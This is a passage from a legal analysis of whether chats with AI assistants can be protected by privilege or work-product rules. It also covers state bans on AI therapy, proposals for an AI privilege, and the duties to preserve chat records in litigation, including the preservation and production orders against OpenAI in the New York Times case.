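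A wellness app might come closer to the counsellors in *Oleszko* if it presented itself as a counselling service and referred users to licensed therapists. But those counsellors were trained people, and their colleagues never opened the files. The comparison would be stronger if a licensed professional supervised the service. A federal court in Massachusetts protected conversations with unlicensed rape crisis counsellors who were supervised in this way.

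The third product has the best claim to privilege because the privilege already exists between patient and clinician. The 1972 draft also covered people who take part in treatment under the therapist's direction or who are needed to pass on messages. A court could treat the software and its vendor the same way. If the user's therapist assigned a journaling tool and read the entries before each session, an entry about panic attacks would resemble a note to the therapist. If the user instead confided in ChatGPT and brought a printout to the next appointment, the original chat would be no more privileged than Ghane's admission interview.

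### States that bar AI therapy

In August 2025, Illinois adopted the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which makes the first two products harder to defend. It prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

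Licensed professionals in Illinois can use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping therapy notes. If a session is recorded or transcribed, the patient must first agree in writing to the use of AI. But clinicians can't let AI conduct therapeutic communication with patients, make therapeutic decisions on its own, or detect emotions. A note-taking tool could therefore be legal and its notes privileged. A chatbot that a therapist assigns for support between sessions would probably break the law, even though conversations with it have a better claim to privilege than conversations with a general assistant.

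*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as having bans by November 2026. The bans differ. According to the law firm Orrick, Nevada's law stops mental health providers from using AI to deliver care directly to patients. Becker's Behavioral Health's *6 states regulating AI in mental health* reports that Tennessee's law targets AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals, with a penalty of $5,000 per violation. Another law in that survey bars chatbots from implying that health privacy rules such as HIPAA, the main federal one, protect what users tell them.

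Other states have been more cautious. Nebraska requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and forbids them from presenting themselves as designed for professional mental health care, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A California bill would have let clinicians use AI for support but barred AI from practising psychotherapy (Ibarra, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026).

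Under these laws, a company that calls its chatbot a therapist may be admitting that it offers an illegal service, even though the label would help its users claim privilege. If the company disclaims therapy to stay within the law, a user's opponents in court can quote the disclaimer as evidence that the chats weren't treatment.

The laws could also influence federal judges. In *Jaffee*, the Court treated agreement among state legislatures as evidence for a privilege, and most of the states that have acted on this question have refused to let software be a therapist. But seven states are far from a consensus, and lawmakers who worry about bad advice haven't necessarily decided that prosecutors should be able to read the conversations.

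### Does secrecy make people more candid?

The argument for therapist privilege depends on a prediction that people will say less if a court can make the listener repeat what they said. The *Jaffee* majority relied on studies cited by psychiatrists' and psychologists' associations. Scalia doubted that most patients think about lawsuits at all.

Research supports the weaker claim that promises of confidentiality matter to some people. The Ninth Circuit cited two studies in which many employees considered confidentiality an important condition for using a workplace counselling service. These employees may have feared that their boss would find out, which a rule about court evidence wouldn't prevent.

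In an experiment by Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997), 562 Californian teenagers listened to a recording of a doctor's visit. Of those who heard the doctor promise confidentiality, 47% said they would be willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. When the promise was unconditional, 72% said they would be willing to return, compared with 62% when the doctor explained the exceptions. These are modest effects on what teenagers said they would do in an imaginary visit, but they suggest that hearing about exceptions makes teenagers less willing to return.

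Privilege itself may matter less, because few people know about it. Shuman and Weiner's *The Privilege Study* (1982) concluded that patients relied mainly on their therapist's ethics, not on the law of evidence. The Fifth Circuit similarly doubted that the possibility of testimony would silence patients who already accept that their therapist may warn a victim. Auster's therapist wrote that the warnings hadn't stopped Auster from reporting violent intentions. But Auster was one patient, and studies of people who stay in therapy miss those whom such warnings drove away.

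People may be frank with a chatbot for a reason other than privilege. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had 239 people talk to a virtual interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it reported less fear of disclosing personal information than those who believed a person did. Users already confide in chatbots without any privilege. *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy* (Lubbe and Epstein, 2025) describes therapy as one of the leading uses of AI.

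This weakens the Court's argument that the evidence wouldn't exist without a privilege. Robbins adds that no empirical evidence shows that an AI privilege is needed for the benefits its supporters expect. But many users may not realise that a court can obtain their chats. Some users of emotional-support chatbots say they are more honest when they can delete their chats. If more users learn that prosecutors can quote their conversations, they may become as guarded as Stevens expected patients to be.

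## Do courts protect AI conversations, and should there be an AI privilege?

The leading American rulings on AI conversations involve people who used an assistant to prepare for a lawsuit or criminal trial, not for therapy. They concern lawyer-client privilege and work-product protection. The privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection lets each side withhold material it prepared for the case, with exceptions when the other side needs it.

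### *United States v. Heppner*

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner of defrauding investors in the company GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. In 2025, when he already had lawyers and knew he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on the arguments he might make in his defence. His lawyers had not suggested that he do this. When FBI agents arrested him that November, they searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

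On 10 February 2026, Rakoff announced that prosecutors could read the documents, and he explained why in an opinion a week later. He wrote that lawyer-client privilege didn't apply because Claude isn't a lawyer, and that this reason alone was enough to reject the claim. He added that the exchanges weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.

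Rakoff found it harder to say whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude to prepare for talks with them. But the lawyers hadn't told him to, so Rakoff asked only whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give such advice, it said it wasn't a lawyer and recommended finding one.

Heppner later shared the contents with his lawyers, but that didn't make the documents privileged. Rakoff wrote in a footnote that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. The same reasoning could apply to anyone who pastes a lawyer's email into a chatbot.

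The work-product claim failed because Rakoff understood the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyers conceded that the documents had affected their strategy but hadn't reflected it when he created them. In *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), the same court had protected a litigant's own preparation without requiring a lawyer to direct it, but Rakoff disagreed with that ruling and wasn't bound by it. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Heppner was convicted of fraud.

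### Four rulings for the litigant

On the day Rakoff announced his decision, Anthony Patti, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case. The plaintiff represented herself and had testified that she asked ChatGPT legal questions, according to the law firm Gray Reed. The company she was suing demanded everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit, but Patti refused. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* quotes his reasoning that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so using one doesn't disclose anything to an adversary. Lee and colleagues report his warning that otherwise almost anything drafted with modern software would lose its work-product protection.

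A federal court in Colorado agreed in March in *Morgan v. V2X*, another employment case with a self-represented plaintiff. The court protected the plaintiff's AI-assisted analysis but ordered the plaintiff to name any AI tool that had received confidential information from the case. It also barred confidential material from consumer AI tools unless the provider's contract forbids training on or disclosing it. Roth and Wexler caution in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that the court's protection of the analysis may carry less weight because the company had asked only for the name of the tool.

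In *Tate Group v. Legacy*, a commercial dispute in the Texas Business Court, Kris Tate had a lawyer but used ChatGPT on his own to work through the case. Judge Grant Dorfman read the conversations privately before ruling on 3 June 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). He protected most of them under a Texas rule that covers material prepared "by or for a party". But he ordered Tate's company to hand over pages that weren't genuine preparation for the lawsuit and to list every document from discovery that it had entered into ChatGPT.

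The next day, a New York state judge blocked the subpoena to OpenAI in *Assini v. Hayward*, a dispute over a lending company in which John Recchio was representing himself. His opponents wanted the prompts, uploads and answers behind his court filings, along with any that mentioned them or the case. The judge found the reasoning in *Morgan* persuasive (Fischer, 2026). She also told Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation and that he could face sanctions if he broke the court's rules on AI.

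### Why the results differ

The table compares the five cases. All are trial-court rulings, so other courts don't have to follow them.

| Case | Did the user have a lawyer? | Protection claimed | Effect of sharing the material with an AI provider | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | Yes | Lawyer-client privilege and work product | Defeated confidentiality | Prosecutors could read the documents |
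| *Warner* | No | Work product | No waiver | Plaintiff kept the material private |
| *Morgan* | No | Work product | No automatic waiver | Plaintiff kept the analysis private but had to name the tool |
| *Tate* | Yes | Work product | No waiver | Company kept most of the chats private |
| *Assini* | No | Work product | No waiver | Judge blocked the subpoena |

Much of the difference comes from the type of protection. Lawyer-client privilege depends on secrecy, so telling an outsider can destroy it. Work-product protection is meant to stop opponents from taking advantage of each other's preparation, so a litigant loses it only by disclosing the material to an adversary or making it much easier for an adversary to get. An AI company that stores a chat and trains on it is an outsider but usually not the adversary.

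Having a lawyer matters less than *Heppner* suggests, since Tate had one too and also acted without the lawyer's direction. ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* attributes Tate's success to the word "party" in the Texas rule and predicts that he would have lost in federal court. It calls that wording an outlier, but Roth and Wexler point out that the federal civil rule also covers documents prepared "by or for another party or its representative".

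The prediction may still be right in some places. In 1981, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held that material a client prepares can't be work product, despite the wording of the federal rule. Under that precedent, a federal judge in Texas could order Tate to produce the same chats that a state judge let him withhold. In 2017, a federal judge in Alabama also refused to protect notes that a defendant had emailed to himself about what to discuss with his lawyers.

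The federal criminal rules also protect documents a defendant makes while preparing a defence, but only from discovery. Heppner couldn't use that rule because the FBI had taken his documents in a search. Richard Kim had a similar problem when he tried to stop the warrant for his ChatGPT records. Courts generally let police seize material before deciding whether any of it is privileged. A separate team or an outside lawyer often then removes the privileged items before the investigators read the rest.

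Rakoff's reliance on Anthropic's privacy policy is the weakest part of his opinion. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, agree with the result but say he should have stopped after finding that Claude wasn't a lawyer and that Heppner had acted alone. They write that Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have similar terms, so his reasoning could expose any document a client writes or stores online. They also cite a 2024 decision in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court above Rakoff's, held that Google's terms of service hadn't ended a user's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails. That decision concerned government searches rather than privilege, but it's hard to see why the same terms should leave a document confidential for one purpose and not the other.

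These rulings offer little protection to the user with panic attacks. If the user asks an assistant to prepare a timeline of symptoms for the lawsuit, the timeline might be work product, at least in Texas. The original message about sleep wouldn't be, because the user didn't write it to prepare for litigation. Even if the timeline is work product, the driver's lawyers could still obtain it by showing that they had a substantial need for it and couldn't get equivalent information without undue hardship.

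### Does existing law already protect more?

Roth and Wexler argue that Rakoff overlooked a test from *United States v. Kovel* (1961). In that case, the Second Circuit held that a client's conversation with an accountant can be privileged if the accountant's help is "necessary, or at least highly useful" for consulting the lawyer. The court compared the accountant to an interpreter and saw no significant difference between an interpreter the lawyer finds and one the client brings along. Roth and Wexler conclude that courts should ask whether the client needed the assistant to get help from the lawyer, regardless of who decided to use it.

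A client might meet this test by using an assistant to organise records before a meeting, or to put an idea into words the lawyer will understand. Roth and Wexler would extend it to clients whose lawyers, such as overworked public defenders, have no time for adequate research. They don't think it would cover every request for a second opinion on a lawyer's advice. They concede that Heppner might have lost under their test, because he might not have been able to show that his lawyers needed the exchanges.

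Robbins reads *Kovel* more narrowly. He argues that the accountant's conversations were privileged because the accountant was helping a lawyer give advice, so the privilege doesn't extend to someone who consults an AI assistant without a lawyer. He relies on *United States v. Ackert* (1999), in which the Second Circuit refused to protect a lawyer's conversations with an investment banker, although they had helped the lawyer advise a client.

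*Kovel* gives each side some support. The client can choose the helper, as Roth and Wexler say, but under the same opinion, clients who talk to their own accountant first and consult a lawyer only later have no privilege for the first conversation. Other courts have made the test stricter. The First Circuit requires the helper to be "nearly indispensable" and says convenience isn't enough. A client who speaks little English and needs an AI translator to write to a lawyer has a strong claim, while one who explores possible defences with Claude to supplement a lawyer's advice has a weak one.

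Some critics of *Heppner* want to avoid the necessity test by comparing Claude to a notepad or Google Docs, which a client can use to prepare for a meeting with a lawyer without having to show that the tool was necessary. Roth and Wexler reply that people use chatbots to gain expertise as well as to record their thoughts, so the comparison would protect even pointless prompts. *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) defends *Heppner* on the related ground that a chatbot takes part in the conversation.

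Much of the appeal of Roth and Wexler's position comes from the high price of human help. Curl and Kshirsagar estimate that a human interpreter for legal work costs $50 to $150 an hour, and a forensic accountant $300 to $500. A client who can afford these helpers can keep the privilege, while one who uses a cheap AI assistant for the same work may lose it.

*Kovel* can't help people who have no lawyer. In *Confidentiality of AI Conversations*, Vyas cites figures showing that about 42% of civil cases in the federal trial courts in 2021 involved someone without one. Vyas considers work-product protection a simpler remedy for them than a new privilege. Federal courts disagree about whether self-represented litigants get the strongest form of that protection, which covers a lawyer's opinions and legal theories. Vyas wants courts to extend it to these litigants and to the answers an assistant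 gives them or, failing that, wants the rules amended. But litigants would still need to know that they could object, and someone who has never heard of work product may hand over the chats.

### The case for a new privilege

Altman's "AI privilege" would go further, because it could protect people who have neither a lawyer nor a lawsuit. He raised the idea in an interview about Thrive AI Health, a venture that promised an AI health coach, according to Business Insider. In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting The New York Times over users' chats, he wrote that "talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". OpenAI has an obvious interest in a privilege, which would make its product more attractive and could spare it some demands for data without necessarily requiring it to store less. But users may need protection whatever the company's motives.

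DT Next's *Chatbot confessions*, an essay that first appeared in The New York Times, sets out a more detailed proposal called "AI interaction privilege". It begins with Jonathan Rinderknecht, whom federal prosecutors accused of starting a fire that later grew into the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. He pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors cited his question to ChatGPT about whether a person is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire, and an earlier message about how "amazing" it had felt to burn a Bible.

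Under the proposal, courts couldn't force disclosure of conversations in which someone seeks advice or tries to work through their feelings. Users could mark a session as protected in the app or claim the privilege later. The privilege would cover Rinderknecht's message about the Bible, which was neither a plan for a crime nor an imminent threat, but not the cigarette question, which the essay treats as equivalent to an internet search.

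The essay argues that many people confide in assistants because they have no one safe or affordable to talk to. Like the majority in *Jaffee*, it predicts that people will hold back if a court can use their words, but it gives no evidence for the prediction.

One of the proposal's exceptions would also undo much of the protection. The provider would have to report users who pose an immediate danger, as many therapists must, but also users who have "already caused harm". A therapist can usually keep a patient's confession to a past crime secret, but an assistant's provider would have to report it. This would discourage the people the proposal is meant to encourage to speak.

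### Robbins's objections

Robbins says established privileges share four features: a trusting human relationship, a listener with an enforceable duty of confidentiality, communications made for a protected purpose, and a public benefit that outweighs the lost evidence. He thinks conversations with AI lack all four. As for public benefit, the Supreme Court refused in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990) to create a privilege for academic peer review, although universities said they depended on confidentiality.

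The best reply is that a legislature could create some of what is missing by imposing a duty of confidentiality on providers, with penalties for breaking it, and by limiting the privilege to certain purposes. Legislation couldn't make an assistant human, so the disagreement is about whether a human relationship is valuable in itself or mainly as a way to secure the other three. Robbins takes the first view. Someone who cares mainly about whether frightened people get help may take the second, but would still need evidence that a privilege makes a difference.

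Robbins also fears that a privilege would mainly protect AI companies from scrutiny, and that they would use it to market chatbots as confidential therapists. A statute could reduce the first danger by giving the privilege to the user alone. A user harmed by an assistant could then waive it and use the chats as evidence against the company. The marketing problem is harder to avoid, because companies could truthfully promise confidentiality.

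Robbins would have legislatures regulate sensitive uses such as crisis support instead of creating a privilege. Providers would keep data for a short time, train on sensitive conversations only with the user's consent, and submit to independent audits. Judges could read disputed chats privately, remove irrelevant passages and restrict who sees the rest. These rules would protect users from a much wider range of harms than a privilege would, including misuse by the provider. The People-First Chatbot Act, a bill in Congress, takes a similar approach. The Office of Congresswoman Foushee (2026) describes it as giving families control over their personal data and remedies when chatbots cause harm.

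But confidentiality rules generally give way to a court's demand for evidence. The federal health privacy law HIPAA, for example, allows disclosure under court orders and some subpoenas. Under Robbins's approach, the driver's lawyers could still get the chat about panic attacks if the user had kept it and a judge found it relevant. The judge might limit who could read it, but the user couldn't know that in advance. The Supreme Court rejected case-by-case balancing in *Jaffee* because of this kind of uncertainty.

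In Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*, the privacy scholar Peter Swire says he could imagine a narrower privilege in "limited circumstances", where a chatbot clearly announces that it is acting as a lawyer or doctor. Users would at least know when they had protection. But in several states, a chatbot that announced it was acting as a therapist would break the new laws on AI therapy.

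### What a statute would have to settle

Arizona came close to adopting an AI privilege in 2026. *House Bill 2410* (Arizona House of Representatives, 2026) has a single operative sentence, which would make a communication with an AI privileged if the person would have had a privilege when seeking the same advice from a human professional. Its sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, a Republican lawmaker and lawyer, argued that people need to speak frankly to get good medical and legal advice. *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace* (Sievers, 2026) reports that he also said a part-time legislature can't keep up with AI and that the bill would let courts develop the details.

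The House passed the bill by 53 votes to 4 on 23 February, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026). A Senate committee held it without a vote in March, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead from 14 June. Even if it had become law, it wouldn't have helped Heppner or Kim, because federal courts apply federal privilege law in criminal cases.

The bill uses Arizona's existing privileges for lawyers, doctors, clergy and behavioural health professionals to define which AI conversations are protected, so recipes and holiday plans are not covered. But a single chat can serve several purposes. A user might ask about sleep, then about panic attacks, and then about how much the driver's insurer is likely to pay. A judge would have to decide which professional the user would have consulted for each message, and whether the question about sleep was a request for medical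 advice.

Letting users switch on a protected mode would make it clearer which conversations are privileged. Robbins objects that people would label ordinary conversations as protected to hide them. Failing to turn the mode on when it is needed may be more common, since someone having a panic attack is unlikely to check the settings first. The New York Times essay therefore proposes also letting users claim the privilege afterwards, but then mixed conversations would again have to be sorted through.

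Most proposals assume that the privilege would belong to the user. The International Center for Law & Economics asks whether the provider should only preserve the records or also assert the privilege on the user's behalf. This matters most when police serve a secret warrant, because users can't object to a search they don't know about. To object for them, a provider would have to read their chats and judge which were privileged. It would be simpler to require police to have an independent reviewer remove privileged chats before investigators see the rest. The privilege would also give employees little protection if their employer can export and disclose the chats from their work accounts.

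If the law protects a conversation with an AI assistant, it should also protect the memories the assistant stores from it. Otherwise, if a user sued a driver over an accident, the driver's lawyers could skip the chat and ask for the note that says "has had panic attacks since the accident". But an assistant may combine protected and unprotected conversations in a single summary. Unless it records which conversation each fact came from, nobody can separate the protected facts later. A statute could require providers to keep that record, or it could protect the whole summary, though courts would then lose some evidence from unprotected conversations.

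Privilege fits an agent's action logs even less well. Lawyer-client privilege covers what a client communicates to a lawyer, but not conduct the lawyer witnesses. By that logic, a user's instruction to find a therapist for panic attacks might be privileged, while the log showing that the agent booked an appointment on Tuesday wouldn't be, even though it would reveal much of what the instruction said. But protecting the whole log could withhold the best evidence of a fraud if the agent had transferred money or deleted files for its user. A person who did the same things by hand would have no privilege for the records.

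Lawmakers would also have to decide what the provider may do with privileged conversations. The International Center for Law & Economics finds it hard to justify hiding chats from courts while a company examines them for training or advertising. It suggests that a credible privilege might require providers to be technically unable or legally forbidden to access them. Roth and Wexler would be less strict about training, at least under existing law. They argue that clients need only take reasonable steps to keep a conversation confidential, and that a model is unlikely to reveal incriminating details about an identifiable person to someone else. Their argument is a reasonable basis for protecting a user who never read the terms, but a poor reason for a legislature to let the company profit from conversations that courts can't see.

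A ban on access would conflict with exceptions that almost everyone wants. A provider can't warn a potential victim about a threat it can't read, unless software detects the threat and alerts someone. The exception for crime and fraud is easier to combine with encryption, because a judge can apply it afterward to copies from the user's own device. The judge could read a disputed chat privately and decide whether the user had sought help with a crime. The Florida defendant's alleged questions about leaving a person in a dumpster would be an obvious candidate for this exception. A statute would also have to specify whether people who sue over psychological harm give up the privilege, as they often do for conversations with a therapist.

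Robbins and the International Center for Law & Economics warn that people could hide ordinary evidence by passing it through an assistant. Attorney-client privilege avoids this problem for documents that already exist, since a bank statement doesn't become privileged when a client gives it to a lawyer. A statute could apply the same rule to uploads. Dorfman's order in *Tate*, which required a list of the documents the company had fed into ChatGPT, shows how a court might enforce that rule.

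Material created in the conversation itself is harder to deal with. Suppose a manager who would once have emailed a colleague about a dangerous product now discusses it only with an assistant, and asks about legal liability in the same conversation. Under a broad privilege, customers injured by the product might never learn what the manager knew. A statute could reduce this risk by excluding business accounts. It could also protect only the request for legal advice, but a judge would then have to separate that request from the rest of the conversation.

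## When does deleting records become destruction of evidence?

People can delete their chats and companies can erase their logs unless a statute requires them to keep the records. Deletion becomes spoliation (destruction of evidence) only if they already had a duty to preserve the record for a lawsuit, but that duty can begin long before anyone sues. In *Fujitsu v. Federal Express* (2001), the Second Circuit held that it begins when a party knows, or should know, that the evidence may be relevant to future litigation.

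*Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003) shows how early the duty to preserve evidence can begin. Laura Zubulake, an equities trader, filed a discrimination complaint against the bank with a federal agency in August 2001. The judge found that the bank's duty had begun in April, because almost everyone who worked with Zubulake already thought she might sue. Some of them had started marking emails about her as privileged, although no lawyer was involved. Once a company expects a lawsuit, the judge wrote, it must suspend routine deletion of relevant material and put a "litigation hold" in place to ensure that staff keep that material.

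For the user with panic attacks, the duty to preserve evidence would probably begin by the time they consulted a lawyer about suing the driver. It would cover chats about the accident, their sleep and their symptoms, but not recipes. The assistant's provider isn't a party to the lawsuit, so it can normally keep erasing old chats on its usual schedule unless someone makes a legal demand for them. But the user may breach the duty by deleting a relevant chat.

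### Rule 37(e), step by step

The current version of Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in effect since 2015, governs what a federal judge can do when a party loses electronic information. Suppose the user's case is in federal court, and they deleted the chat about panic attacks a week after hiring a lawyer.

The judge first decides whether the user had a duty to preserve the chat, which they did, because they were already planning to sue.

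Next, the judge decides whether the user lost the chat by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it. The rule doesn't require perfection, according to the committee that drafted it. Judges can consider what preservation would have cost, how much the party knew about technology, and whether a system was deleting data routinely and in good faith. A user who didn't know about an automatic deletion setting has a better excuse than a company with a legal department, and someone who deleted the chat by hand has almost no excuse.

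The judge then checks whether the parties can restore the chat or replace it from another source. If the user emailed a copy to a doctor, Rule 37(e) allows no sanction. The assistant's saved memory, "has had panic attacks since the accident," would replace only part of the chat, because it leaves out the user's own words and perhaps the date.

If the chat is gone for good, the sanction depends on the harm to the other side and on the user's intent.

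| What the judge finds | What the judge can do under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| The loss harms the other side, but the party didn't intend to deprive it of the evidence | Repair the harm and no more, for example by letting lawyers tell the jury about the deletion or by excluding some of the party's own evidence |
| The party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence | Presume that the evidence was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, dismiss the case, or enter judgment against the party |

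Before 2015, the Second Circuit let juries assume that evidence a party had lost through negligence was unfavorable to that party. The present rule was written to end this, and it requires a finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. People rarely admit to this, so judges usually infer intent from circumstances such as the timing of the loss and whether only damaging items disappeared. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the Second Circuit held that the other side needs to show only that intent is more likely than not.

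### What users have to keep

An AI privilege would let the user withhold the chat about panic attacks, but they would still have to keep it while the lawsuit was under way. The duty to preserve evidence is separate from the duty to disclose it, so a party has to keep even letters to their own lawyer. They normally list what they are withholding, and a judge can read the disputed items privately. If the user deletes a chat because they think it is privileged, nobody can check whether they were right.

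Most lawsuits over car accidents are in state courts, which have their own rules on destruction of evidence. In *Allied Concrete v. Lester* (2013), Isaiah Lester had sued Allied Concrete over a crash with one of its trucks that killed his wife. After the company's lawyers asked about his Facebook page, his lawyer had an assistant tell him to "clean up" the account, and he deleted 16 photos. The company recovered the photos before trial, but the judge still ordered the lawyer to pay $542,000 and Lester to pay $180,000. In federal court, Rule 37(e) alone would not have allowed sanctions because the photos were recovered, though judges there have other ways to punish lawyers and clients who lie during discovery.

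A user can start a deletion that an automatic process later completes. In *Gatto v. United Air Lines* (2013), an injured airport worker deactivated his Facebook account during his lawsuit, and Facebook permanently deleted it 14 days later. The judge let the jury hold the loss against him even if he hadn't meant to destroy anything. Today a federal judge would have to find intent before allowing that. But letting the 30-day period run out after deleting an assistant's chat is a similar mistake, and the user would be wise to try to recover the chat before then.

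### When deletion is a crime

Section 1519 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to knowingly destroy, alter or conceal a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation. The law also covers people who destroy records in contemplation of an investigation that has not started. Bradley Heppner knew he was a target when he used Claude to prepare his defence. If he had deleted those documents to keep them from the FBI, he could have faced this charge as well as fraud charges.

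Congress passed the law in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron. As federal regulators began to look into Enron in October 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, urged employees to follow the firm's document retention policy. The employees then shredded large quantities of paper. A jury convicted the firm under an older statute against corruptly persuading others to destroy documents.

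In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the firm's conviction because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was acting wrongly or had a particular official proceeding in mind. The Court did not rule that the shredding was innocent. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that retention policies are common in business and exist partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that a manager ordinarily does nothing wrong by telling staff to follow a valid policy.

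Under the decision, a short retention period for an assistant's memory isn't criminal merely because the provider adopted it to avoid answering subpoenas.

### Google's disappearing chats

Google's internal messaging system shows how a default deletion setting can become misconduct. For years, it deleted one-to-one messages between employees after 24 hours unless someone turned history on. When the game company Epic and others sued Google over its app store, Google told employees under a litigation hold to save relevant messages, but it let each of them decide which were relevant and didn't check whether they complied.

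In March 2023, Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep chat messages from its opponents. Google had assured him that it was preserving evidence, but it chose not to switch on chat history for everyone under the litigation hold. Donato compared its approach to "don't ask, don't tell". He later told the jury it could infer that the missing messages were unfavourable to Google, and in December 2023 the jury found for Epic.

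Two other federal judges considered the same default and imposed no sanction. In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search and said a sanction wouldn't change that result. But he warned that companies that leave it to employees to preserve evidence do so at their peril. In 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote in a case about online advertising that Google's conduct might well deserve punishment, but she had already found it liable on the evidence that survived.

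The courts faulted Google for leaving automatic deletion on by default after its duty to preserve evidence had begun, when it could easily have stopped the deletion. None of these rulings made disappearing messages unlawful in themselves.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI faced a harder version of this problem, because the messages belonged to its customers. The New York Times sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023, alleging that the company had trained models on Times articles and that ChatGPT reproduced them. Chats containing Times articles could help prove the second claim, while other chats could support OpenAI's defence that people mostly use ChatGPT for other purposes.

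OpenAI stored tens of billions of conversations, but it kept erasing temporary chats and those that users deleted. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused a request from the publishers suing it to make it preserve everything, but she asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. She imagined a user who had found a way around the Times' paywall, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete everything. If many people did this, the surviving chats would make infringement look rarer than it was.

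By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would keep such chats without a court order. In her *Order* of 13 May, Wang (2025) therefore directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. In a second *Order* three days later, Wang (2025) refused to reconsider, but acknowledged that it was still unclear whether deleted chats differed from the others and whether keeping them all was proportionate to the needs of the case.

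Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case, upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. This was thin evidence for keeping the deleted chats of millions of people, most of whom had surely never tried to get around a paywall. But the judges couldn't have tested that inference if the chats had been erased, which is why courts often order preservation before deciding what is relevant.

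The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and developers who used OpenAI's models without zero data retention. OpenAI says Wang clarified on 27 May that Enterprise accounts were exempt.

In August, Wang approved a plan to examine a sample of the chats marked for deletion, according to MLex's *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025). The results are not public. In October, the two sides agreed, with Wang's approval, to end OpenAI's duty to save new data as of 26 September. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to continue saving the output of certain listed accounts, according to *New York Federal Court’s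 OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, by the lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan.

The two sides settled this by agreement, so Wang never had to rule on whether the broad order was proportionate. The European exemption also does not establish that European privacy law overrides an American preservation order.

### The 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read chats that nobody had deleted. In its appeal, OpenAI (2025) says the publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million and eventually accepted 20 million. OpenAI compresses older chats and can't search their text until it decompresses them, which is one reason the parties agreed on a sample.

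OpenAI and the publishers then disagreed about how much of the sample of 20 million chats OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI offered to search it for chats connected to the publishers' articles. It cited the publishers' estimate that such chats made up between 0.001% and 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations, which would be 200 to 1,200 chats in the sample. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, after removing information that identified users. She later explained that the chats not connected to the articles were also relevant to OpenAI's defence.

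Removing names, contact details and identification numbers doesn't remove everything private. OpenAI pointed out that a chat could still discuss someone's finances or immigration status. "I have had panic attacks since the accident" contains no name or number, so the removal process could leave it unchanged.

Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026. Because users had shared their chats voluntarily, he considered their privacy interest weaker than that of people whose phones the government had wiretapped. He also found no case that required a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

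According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample of chats OpenAI had to hand over covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise accounts. Deleted chats had caused much public concern, but a user who had deleted a sensitive conversation early enough was safer from this disclosure than one who had left it in the history.

OpenAI's first version of the sample contained more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, or about 950 per conversation, according to the sanctions brief from the Times and the other publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the main period for gathering evidence ended.

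### 88 million more, and the request for sanctions

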